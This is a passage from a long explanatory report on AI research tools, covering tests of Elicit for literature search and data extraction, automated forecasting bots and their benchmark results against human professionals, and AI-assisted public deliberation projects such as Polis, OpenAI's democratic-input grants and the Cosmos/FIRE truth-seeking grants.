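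Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested the search and screening stages in February and March 2025 with Elicit Pro, a paid version. They gave it the questions from four finished reviews and compared its selections with the original ones. Elicit's average sensitivity, the share of relevant studies it selected, was 39.5%. The original searches reached 94.5%, and researchers generally want at least 90%. The comparison slightly overstates the original searches' sensitivity because it doesn't count studies that neither method found, but the gap is still far too large for Elicit to replace an ordinary search.

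The counts for each review show where Elicit lost the studies.

| Review | Studies in the original review | Found by Elicit's search | Kept after Elicit's screening | Relevant studies only Elicit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| Physical activity programs | 50 | 23 | 12 | 1 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
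| Total | 195 | 104 | 70 | 11 |

Elicit's search missed 91 of the 195 studies, and its screening wrongly rejected another 34. Most of the missed studies were in Semantic Scholar, so the main problem was how Elicit searched rather than which papers it had access to. Lau and Golder also found that users can inspect every screening decision but can't see or repeat the full search. This is a weakness in a product built on checkable steps, since the search was the least visible stage and lost the most studies. Users can catch a wrong answer by checking its supporting quotation, but this doesn't help them notice a missing paper.

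Before screening, Elicit's search was no more precise than the original searches, where precision is the share of papers found that belonged in the review. Elicit's four lists of 500 papers contained 115 known to be relevant, or about 6%, compared with 7.55% for the original searches. Lau and Golder report a precision of 41.8% for Elicit, but they measured it after Elicit had screened the results.

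Elicit's screening made some strange mistakes. It let through nine studies from before 2015, which the criteria excluded, and when one paper appeared twice in the results, it accepted one copy and rejected the other. But Elicit also found 11 relevant studies that experienced searchers had missed, which makes it useful as an extra search.

Bernard, Sagawa and colleagues (2025) tested Elicit's April 2023 version in *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review*. According to Lau and Golder, it found three of the 17 studies in one review (18%), along with three relevant studies that the review had missed. The 2025 version found between 24% and 67% of the studies in the four later reviews. Elicit may have improved, but results vary too much between topics to measure the improvement from one earlier review.

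Elicit does much better at extracting data from papers it already has. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested the July 2024 version on 30 articles, asking it to extract who took part, how the study worked and the main result for the review. Of the 90 extractions, 80 were complete and three lacked a single data point. The researchers counted all 83 as correct, which gives the reported 92% for both precision and recall. The description of the study was always complete, but only 22 of the 30 main results were. Four extractions contained false data, including numbers that appeared nowhere in the article.

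ChatGPT scored 91% for precision and 89% for recall on the same articles, close enough to Elicit's scores that the difference could be due to chance. Elicit therefore showed no clear advantage in accuracy over a general chatbot, but it was more convenient because it could process all the articles at once.

Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, got less favorable results using Elicit in August and September 2024. They compared its data on 20 randomized trials with summaries by trained nursing and health researchers, using seven items per trial. Elicit gave the same information for 20.7% of the items and more for 29.3%. It left out something important for 45.7% and gave different or wrong information for 4.3%. It left something out about the effects of the treatment, usually the most important item, in 19 of the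 20 trials.

The two tests' headline figures differ, but both found false or deviating data in about 4% of cases, and in both Elicit had the most trouble with study results. Helms Andersen and colleagues had refined their instructions over four rounds, while Bianchi and colleagues mostly used Elicit's standard columns. Bianchi and colleagues also treated the human summaries as the reference, so some of the omissions may only reflect a different view of what mattered. They cite the company's claim that Elicit is 13% to 26% more accurate than trained research staff, but neither test supports such an advantage.

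Review teams mostly use Elicit as an assistant and check its work. The team behind the low-carbohydrate diet review found discrepancies between Elicit and its human reviewers in three of 15 studies, affecting about 0.9% of data fields. For *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, three researchers divided up Elicit's extractions and checked all of them. *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (2026) describes giving Elicit the same criteria and form as eight human reviewers, who then discussed any disagreements. Helms Andersen and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with Elicit or ChatGPT replacing the second of the two people who normally extract the data.

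None of these tests covered Elicit's written reports. *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Adults with Type 2 Diabetes* used Elicit to find and organize studies but deliberately left out its automatic report in favor of a synthesis the researchers wrote themselves.

### The spinoff and later funding

Ought funded its research with donations, and its donors in 2019 included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the Long-Term Future Fund at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the Future of Life Institute. When people asked in 2022 how it would fund Elicit, Ought mentioned donations from users and perhaps a paid service for research organizations.

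Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to the new company in 2023. According to Ought, an independent board of Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision, with advice from nonprofit lawyers. Two of the members had ties to the project, since Evans had worked on the film-review experiment and Christiano had given money. Still, a nonprofit's staff have a conflict of interest when they sell its main asset to a company they are about to join, so a separate board with an independent valuation was a sensible protection. Ought didn't announce the price or the size of the stake it kept, so outsiders can't judge whether it got a good deal.

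The board argued that the sale would let Elicit raise more money and was financially prudent for Ought because of the value of its stake. The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years but said it might resume work if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

The venture firm Fifty Years led Elicit's $9 million seed round. Other investors included Google chief scientist Jeff Dean and GitHub co-founder Tom Preston-Werner. At the time, Elicit reported more than 200,000 monthly users.

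In February 2025, Elicit raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation, which gave the new investors roughly a fifth of the company. Spark Capital and Footwork led the round. Elicit said it would expand beyond academic research and help organizations in many industries make decisions. It argued that AI could reshape the world economy as early as 2027 and that institutions lacked the tools to cope.

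Neither announcement included a revenue figure. Elicit sells subscriptions with higher usage limits and more features than its free version, and its customers include academics and companies. It reported more than 400,000 monthly users in early 2025. By autumn 2026 it claimed that over 5 million researchers trusted it, but that isn't a monthly figure, so we can't compare the two to tell how fast regular use has grown.

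## Teams building automated forecasters, from 2023

Ought abandoned its forecasting tools because they didn't help with the research behind a forecast. LLMs can now do much of that research. Since 2023, startups, academics and hobbyists have built systems that take a question, research it and return a probability without human help. By mid-2026 the best were about as accurate as professional forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

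### From a question to a probability

Metaculus enters its own simple bots in its tournaments as a baseline and has published the prompt they use. One of their questions in early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the document that begins a stock market listing, before 15 March.

The bot's program fills in the prompt with the question, background, resolution criteria and fine print. It also gets recent articles from AskNews, a news search service, and adds a summary of them as a report from a "research assistant". The prompt gives the LLM the role of a professional forecaster in a job interview. Before giving a probability, the LLM has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the answer could turn out No and one way it could be Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the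 world usually changes slowly.

Asking about the status quo is a rough substitute for finding the base rate, how often similar events have happened. If 3 of 40 comparable companies had filed within ten weeks of similar rumours, a forecaster might start at 7.5% and then adjust for what is unusual about OpenAI. More carefully designed bots calculate the base rate explicitly.

The LLM's answers vary from run to run, so the program runs it five times and combines the results. If the five runs gave 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 20%, the last perhaps based on a misread article, the mean would be 7.6% but the median 5%.

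Many builders then correct the bot's calibration with Platt scaling, which works on log-odds, like the extremizing step in the Good Judgment Project. The new log-odds are a × (old log-odds) + b, with a and b chosen to fit the bot's past results. For an overconfident bot that also overestimates the chance of Yes, a might be 0.7 and b −0.3. A forecast of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which become 1.24, or about 78%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, this correction lowered bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

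Calibration corrects only some forecasting errors. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had a Brier score of 0.146 when asked for a probability. Averaging three of its answers gave 0.143, and Platt scaling gave 0.129. The human baseline was 0.061. Platt scaling changes how confident the forecasts are but keeps them in the same order, so it can't help a model tell likely events from unlikely ones. A standard measure of that skill is how often an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't. It was 72% for Claude both before and after scaling, and 96% for the humans.

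A bot has to do better research to improve on that. GreeneiBot2 won Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, and its maker says it uses several news and research services at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. In a survey of 39 entrants in the autumn 2025 tournament, prize winners' bots made an average of about 28 LLM calls per question, compared with about 7 for the other bots. Bots that used more sources of information also tended to score higher. These are correlations among a few dozen self-reported designs, and the survey compared so many features that some would look important by chance.

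In that tournament, the five best elaborate bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Simple bots gain about 0.9 points a month as new LLMs come out, so this lead equaled roughly 6 to 12 months of that improvement. Before then, elaborate designs had made little difference. One of Metaculus's own simple bots won outright in early 2025, but none of them made the top ten in spring 2026.

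### Training on resolved questions

Some teams also retrain the LLM itself. They have it forecast questions whose answers they already know, then adjust it to make high-scoring forecasts more likely. The startup Mantic did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, the model's Baseline score (0 for always answering 50%) rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. After similar training, Foresight-32B, a small model from the company Lightning Rod, got a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions (lower is better), compared with 0.211 for a much larger model without that training.

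Training can make a small, cheap model nearly as good at forecasting as a large one. *AI forecasting in 2026* found no published case in which a model trained for forecasting clearly beat the best general LLMs of the day. One obstacle is the limited supply of forecasting questions, and some funders have wanted to pay for software that writes new ones.

In Ought's terms, this is outcome-based training. It rewards a probability that scores well, regardless of the reasoning that came before it, so the bot's written explanations may not improve along with its forecasts.

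### Early results and leaked answers

The best-known early system, by Danny Halawi and colleagues, already had most of these parts. It searched for news, ran a retrained LLM several times and combined the answers. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) reports a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. The system nearly matched the crowd on sports but was far behind on environment and energy. It beat the crowd only when it could choose questions based on where it had already done well.

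*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) pooled the forecasts of several LLMs, without news search, and found that the pool rivalled a human crowd. The LLMs' forecasts also improved substantially when the models were given human forecasts.

Other claims from this period depended on backtesting, or asking a system to forecast events that have already happened. A startup can rerun the same questions after every change to its bot, which no human forecaster can do. But the LLM's training data may include the outcome, and instructing it to ignore that information doesn't work well. A search engine can also return articles written after the supposed date of the forecast.

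One backtested system scored 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, just ahead of the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Without Platt scaling, which had not been applied to the crowd's forecasts, it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Halawi found that the result didn't hold up on other questions, and wrongly dated search results may have helped the system. A later system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. Its builders measured leaks in 1.65% of search results, and one leaked answer can matter a lot when the margin is 0.003.

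### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Answers can't leak when the questions are about the future. In Metaculus's tournaments, bots and ten of its Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions before anyone knows the outcome, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros hadn't answered, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. It then combined the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median.

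The table gives the bot team's average score against the Pros. A negative score means that the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
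| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

If the Pros give the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 70% probability, the bots score −20 for giving it 57% and −1.25 for giving it 69%. The gap between the bots and the Pros therefore went from large to negligible in about a year, after four seasons with no clear trend.

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The interval in the table, calculated from the p-value of 0.935, is compatible with a modest lead for either side. About a hundred questions are enough to detect a gap of 20 points, but usually too few to detect a gap of 3.

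Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. The teams were closer than these results suggest, apparently because the bots gained more from being combined. Combining helps only if the bots are good; when Wilson pooled all 274 of the summer's bots, they scored −12.08.

In February, Metaculus had projected that AI would overtake its Pros by mid-2027. That projection was for single LLMs with a standard prompt, so a team of elaborate bots could match the Pros sooner without proving it wrong. The tournaments also cover only questions that resolve within months. The Pros can use LLMs in their own research, so they are no longer a purely human baseline.

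### ForecastBench and its frozen baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters. About half its questions come from prediction platforms such as Manifold and Polymarket. A program generates the rest from data such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that an LLM can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet.

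In its original tests, *ForecastBench* (2024) gave some LLMs news articles and some the crowd's current forecast. Builders can now enter systems of any design. In October 2025, the best LLM had a Brier score of 0.101, and the superforecasters had a better 0.081. FRI calculated that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026 if it kept improving at the same rate.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July. The leading system came from a startup, Cassi AI. It breaks a question into subquestions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several LLMs and has another LLM weigh their reasoning. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one FRI measured would appear by chance about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google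 DeepMind also scored too close to the superforecasters to show which was more accurate. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which usually require more judgment than the data questions.

The comparison has a serious weakness because FRI last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the questions AI gets now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' time and so has an interest in the answer, but FRI acknowledges the same problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly data questions with short time horizons.

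The questions from prediction platforms have a separate problem, because ForecastBench tells entrants the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with that price. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price and would have scored better by copying it. None, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A high rank on these questions may mostly show that a forecaster knows when to submit the market price unchanged.

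A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark is unfair to AI because it compares a single LLM with the median of many superforecasters. The objection was reasonable in 2025 but matters less now that leading entries such as Cassi's combine several LLMs.

### The Metaculus Cup of summer 2026

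The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots, though Metaculus (2026) doesn't let bots win its prizes. A season has about 50 questions. A simple Metaculus bot came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, and Preseen's bot came third in spring 2026, behind two people. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, but it doesn't give the winning margin. Partway through the season, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

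These results don't establish that machines now beat the world's best forecasters. The entrants aren't necessarily the best, and luck matters a lot over only 50 questions. The scoring also rewards being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favors a program that can check the news continually. De Neufville, who writes *Telling the Future* and works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The first Cup win is better evidence when combined with the near-ties in Metaculus's own tournaments, where the opponents were professionals and the conditions were stricter.

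### The builders

Liang finished ahead of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. Hobbyists have done well throughout, and they built seven of the top ten bots in the spring tournament, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. In the autumn 2025 survey, the time people spent on a bot was almost uncorrelated with its score. If one person can match a funded company on accuracy, the companies will probably have to compete on something else, such as private data or service.

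FutureSearch sells forecasts to anyone through its website. Its forecast about halving the rate of colds cost Astral Codex Ten $8 and cited 212 sources. FutureSearch put the probability at 7%, Preseen's system at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster at 5–10%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two systems may run on similar LLMs that read the same articles, and nobody can score the answers until 2040. FutureSearch came fifth in the summer Cup. It also bets on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on the outcome of events. Its $100,000 stake there grew by 6% between June and September, which is too short a period to prove much.

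Mantic gives its system specialised, paywalled data. Its co-founder Toby Shevlane says customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic tells a large American company how regulation in that company's industry might develop and has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Its bot came fourth out of 173 in the spring tournament.

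Preseen's co-founder Theo Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. A return of about 55,000 times the stake takes much more than accuracy. AI can search hundreds of markets a week for wrong prices, and Summer said he couldn't repeat the result because he had already taken the easy money. The tournaments are better evidence of Preseen's accuracy. Its two bots came second and fifth in spring, but it missed the top five in the summer Cup. Veniamin Veselovsky, the other co-founder, says hedge funds are the quickest to buy.

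These companies grew out of a field meant to help officials and the public, but traders are the customers who can most easily profit from a good forecast.

### Cheap forecasts and human judgment

Human superforecasters are so slow and expensive that only a few institutions use them, for their most important questions. The hope is that with AI forecasts at a few dollars each, anyone reading about a new charity could check how likely it is to succeed. FutureSearch co-founder Dan Schwarz expects that by 2030 today's decision-making will look like "complete Stone Age thinking".

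This argument holds even if AI never gets much better than people at forecasting. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans on events such as elections, because human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can know. So far, the 2026 results are consistent with that prediction.

IARPA's forecasts were accurate, but officials mostly ignored them. De Neufville thinks a probability for a single outcome is more useful to researchers than to decision-makers, who need to know why the outcome is likely and what would change its probability. He expects AI to help because it can answer follow-up questions. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving likewise warned that a good track record often fails to convince decision-makers, and asked for tools that explain forecasts. It also wanted more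 useful questions, since few people would act differently if a candidate's chances rose from 45% to 60%.

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks a number alone is enough, but it is less clear whether a machine's explanation can provide what is missing. An LLM can write a persuasive rationale that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Coefficient Giving suggested testing explanations in general by changing the factor the model cites and seeing whether its answer changes. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group that monitors American democracy, publishes the reasoning of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside experts' forecasts, so readers can at least compare them.

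Conditional forecasts matter most for policy but are the least tested. About a year before Astral Codex Ten discussed the problem, FRI found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasts. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect. If a weak economy helps the Democrats win an election and then continues, their victory will predict a weak economy without having caused it. FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study whether AI can tell prediction from causation, since researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

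People may also ignore a forecast they don't like. The blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement is putting money and effort into. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at. He may be right, since AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Earlier in 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open math problems, within the year, and he counts this among their failures. But almost any important question is unusual in some way, so readers who want to dismiss a forecast can nearly always find a reason.

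Others fear that people will accept the machine's answer and stop thinking for themselves. In the most relevant experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues studied 991 participants. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that those who could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts that were 24% to 28% more accurate. This doesn't show that they reasoned better, because copying good advice would also have improved their accuracy. To find out, researchers would have to test people without the assistant after they had used it for a few months.

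Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, treats his company's AI like another professional whose opinion he can weigh against his own. This is probably easier for someone with years of practice. In IARPA's hybrid competition, seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. Heavy reliance on AI could also weaken crowd forecasts. Averaging works because people make different mistakes, and their mistakes will be more alike if they all ask the same few LLMs.

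## Programs for public deliberation and truth-seeking, from 2023

Since 2023, several funders and nonprofits have used AI to try to improve how the public argues about questions such as how a chatbot should talk about vaccines or whether a city should allow Uber. Unlike forecasts, these questions can't be settled by waiting to see what happens. Some of these organizations look for positions that opposing groups can all accept. Others want software that makes people question what they already believe.

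### OpenAI's democratic inputs

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) announced ten $100,000 grants from the company's nonprofit for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code for others to reuse. Teams had 14 weeks to do this under the planned schedule.

OpenAI suggested questions about how its models behave, such as when an assistant should give medical advice, or what mix of people an image generator should draw when a user asks for "a CEO". It chose this subject so it could compare a model that followed the public's policy with one that didn't. It cared more about the methods than the answers, and the results were not binding.

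OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied and ten won grants.

The Collective Dialogues team wanted policies that people across political divides would support. An AI drafted clauses from what participants said, experts edited them, and participants voted on the result. When the participants were American, every guideline the process produced, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

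That is a striking result on a divisive subject, but a process that searches for clauses everyone likes may produce clauses that decide very little. One of the most popular, with 85% support on average, was roughly that the policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise. The team also found a small group in every session who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting overruled them.

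Generative Social Choice, a project by a group that included Harvard computer scientists, tried to avoid overruling such people. It replaces the single consensus statement with a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion proportionally. If five statements represent 100 people, any 20 who share a view should get a statement that reflects it. This protects sizeable minorities, but someone still has to turn the five statements into one rule for the chatbot.

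The third project came from Rappler, a Philippine news organization, which held discussions online and in person. Its main lesson was that speech-recognition software such as OpenAI's Whisper struggled with Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. This made the discussions hard to transcribe, and errors in the transcripts would affect any later analysis.

Other findings cast doubt on how well a single exercise represents public opinion. Some teams found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. Many found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. Some of that change may come from how the teams measured opinion, but either way, a company might have written a different rule if it had asked a day later.

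OpenAI responded by forming a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models and run pilots with the grantees' prototypes. As of January 2025, according to an index, the repository where OpenAI (2023) collected the teams' code had not been updated since March 2024. The wider effort continued in a different form, and in August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), and changed some of the text. OpenAI still decided which disagreements to act on, so the public's role was advisory.

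### From scattered comments to a map of opinion

OpenAI named Polis as one of the projects that inspired its call. Polis replaces comment threads with votes. An organizer writes a question and adds a few starting statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass, and they can submit short statements for others to vote on. They cannot reply to one another, which leaves few opportunities for trolling.

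The software keeps a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, where 1 means agree, −1 means disagree and 0 means pass. With 200 statements, each person's votes are a point in a 200-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which people differ most and uses them to place everyone on a flat map. A clustering algorithm then sorts people who are close together into a few groups. It uses only the votes, so the groups may not match political parties or age groups.

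Polis also looks for statements that every group supports. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees as (number who agreed + 1) / (number who voted + 2), and multiplies the groups' estimates. The extra 1 and 2 keep a statement with few votes from getting an extreme estimate.

Suppose there are two groups, one of 80 people and one of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall support | Polis's consensus score |
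|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 2 | 77% | 76/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| B | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

A majority vote would favor statement A, but Polis ranks B far higher because the small group opposes A. People who want attention for their ideas therefore have a reason to write statements the other side can accept.

Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, analyzes text such as survey answers or interview transcripts. An LLM splits each comment into separate claims. For example, "The night buses are too rare and I don't feel safe waiting for them" becomes one claim about frequency and another about safety. The software groups similar claims into topics, and the LLM names and summarizes each one. A reader can click from the summary to a claim and from there to the original comment. Some organizers combine voting, to measure support, with an LLM, to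 explain what the groups think.

Every step can distort the results. The organizer's starting statements influence what people discuss, and most participants vote on only some statements, so the software fills in the missing votes before drawing the map. The number of groups depends partly on the algorithm, and readers will tend to see three clusters as three camps even if opinion varies gradually from one side to the other.

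The LLM adds problems of its own. When it splits a comment, it can drop a condition, so someone who writes "I'd accept cameras if the police couldn't see the footage" may be counted as supporting cameras. It can also summarize different proposals as an agreement too vague to be useful, for instance by turning "the government should license AI models" and "users should be able to sue" into "participants want more accountability". And it can give one person's claim as much space as a claim that 200 people made.

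Links to the originals let a reader catch many of these errors, but only for comments that made it into the summary. Elicit's supporting quotations have the same weakness. A reader can find an omitted opinion only by reading a sample of the raw comments, and few officials who commission a summary will want to do that.

### Four nonprofits

Polis began in 2012 as a small Seattle startup's product, and a nonprofit, the Computational Democracy Project, now maintains it and publishes its code. Its best-known use was in Taiwan in 2015, when vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic volunteers ran with the government's support, used it to discuss Uber. Participants started in opposing camps but agreed on matters such as insurance and licensed drivers, and the government's later rules reflected much of that agreement. This result came from counting votes and from a government that had agreed to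 consider participants' views. It predates LLMs, although The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* credits AI with "very promising results in Taiwan and elsewhere".

The technologist Peter Eckersley, who died in 2022, founded the AI Objectives Institute to study how AI could serve goals people actually want. The institute worked with vTaiwan and the British think tank Chatham House on Recursive Public, another of the ten projects OpenAI funded. In 2024 the engineer Takahiro Anno, who finished fifth in the election for governor of Tokyo, used the institute's tool Talk to the City to sort voters' comments while he revised his manifesto.

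Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which was OpenAI's partner on public input in 2023. It runs "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public discuss how AI should behave. In an experiment with Anthropic, about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a small model on the rules with the widest support. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias on a standard test.

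This went further than OpenAI's grants because the public's statements shaped a model. Anthropic's staff first had to merge similar statements and reword them as training instructions, another step at which their meaning could change. The exercise had a small but lasting effect on Anthropic's products, as the company used one of the resulting principles, on respect for disability rights, in training Claude 3. Huang had joined Anthropic as a researcher by 2025.

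The Society Library, founded by Jamie Joyce, collects the arguments people make about a subject in articles, reports and videos, and arranges them in a map that connects each claim to the points for and against it. One of its maps covers the debate over closing Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Such a map can include a good argument that only one person has made, which might be overlooked in a vote. But because the Society Library doesn't count votes, its maps don't show how many people hold each view, which is usually the first thing a politician wants to know.

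### The Cosmos and FIRE grants

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, thinks people find the truth by criticizing each other, and that AI could either help with this or quietly stop it. In May 2025, FIRE and the Cosmos Institute, a charity for technologists interested in philosophy, launched a $1 million program for "truth-seeking AI" (FIRE, 2025). The $1 million includes computing time from the company Prime Intellect. A typical grant is $1,000 to $10,000, and the recipient has 90 days to build a working prototype.

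The program draws on John Stuart Mill's case for free speech. If a suppressed opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it is partly true, they lose the part they were missing. Even if it is false, they lose the argument that would have reminded them why their own view is right. Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do* suggests that Mill would define truth-seeking as creating conditions in which people can expose and correct errors. On this account, a good tool has to make users' mistakes easier to find, even if it can't provide the answer.

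Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists 27 projects. Argument Debugger finds gaps in reasoning and suggests fixes, and BridgingBot tries to make heated online conversations more productive. TruthLens compares the answers of different AI models to detect censorship. If every project received the usual maximum of $10,000, the grants totaled $270,000, which is less than the combined value of three OpenAI grants.

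A second cohort combined truth-seeking projects with winners from Cosmos's general track. Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* describes the largest cohort so far, with 33 truth-seeking projects. One tests whether the evidence an AI forecaster looks up improves its forecasts. Another, OpenEvidence, is a browser extension that shows readers a claim's sources and the evidence against it.

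The best-described prototype is Consider, by a team at Oxford. It is for moral disagreements so sensitive that people avoid discussing them even with those who might agree. Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* explains how it works. The user picks a topic and states an opinion, and an LLM asks questions until the two agree on a summary. The user then sets a "disagreeability level" and spends ten minutes arguing with the LLM, which takes the opposite side. Afterwards, the LLM gives feedback on the user's moral beliefs and on where the two agreed.

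When the team held a seminar with 16 experts, even they instinctively tried to beat the machine instead of reflecting on their own views. They also questioned whether encountering disagreement makes people revise their beliefs at all. This doubt is serious because most of these projects depend on disagreement having that effect.

DeliberationBench, a project in the second cohort, may offer a better way to test such tools. It compares an AI's influence on people's opinions with the effect of discussion among a diverse group of people. If talking to an AI changes opinions much as a good discussion would, that is some reassurance, though human discussion can mislead too. The comparison doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are correct. One of the researchers, Paul de Font-Reaulx, has since co-founded Sophron Research, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.

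Another grant supported Thought Refractor, which turns a text into diagrams of its argument and became the startup Wondering. Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!* reports that a language model that tracks how words change meaning over time led to a paper at a major conference. These are respectable results for grants of this size. They show that the program finds capable people, but showing that anyone reasons better after using what those people built would take a controlled study, which can't be done with $10,000 in 90 days.

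Larger awards exist for more mature projects. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026) describes a Mozilla incubator that planned to give ten democracy projects $50,000 each, with up to $250,000 more for the strongest. Its call for applications included tools for collective verification and consensus-building, but applicants needed a working technology that people already used.

### The Reality Test Project

FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, describes a far bigger plan in *The Reality Test Project*, an essay in his newsletter, The Eternally Radical Idea. He asks what would happen if AI systems challenged the entire body of human scholarship. The systems would flag research to redo or abandon. They would also search archives and foreign-language publications for good work ignored because it was unfashionable or politically inconvenient.

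Building on Mill's argument, Lukianoff says that knowledge grows when people try to prove each other wrong, but that conformity and fear have made this too risky in many academic fields. He says that about one in six professors report being punished or threatened with punishment for things they said. An AI has no career to lose, so it can raise the objections that people keep to themselves. He wants several competing systems in private institutions outside academia, to prevent AI from becoming an authority in its own right, which he calls a "silicon pope".

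The project is still a concept that Lukianoff and the neuroscientist Heather Berlin are developing for a book. It has no grantees of its own, and Lukianoff points to existing Cosmos projects as early signs that it could work. One is Replication Radar, which scans a research field for warning signs such as small samples and groups of authors who mostly cite each other. (Cosmos lists it in its general track, not the one it runs with FIRE.) It identified most of the papers involved in psychology's replication crisis, when many famous results failed to hold up, using only data from before the crisis.

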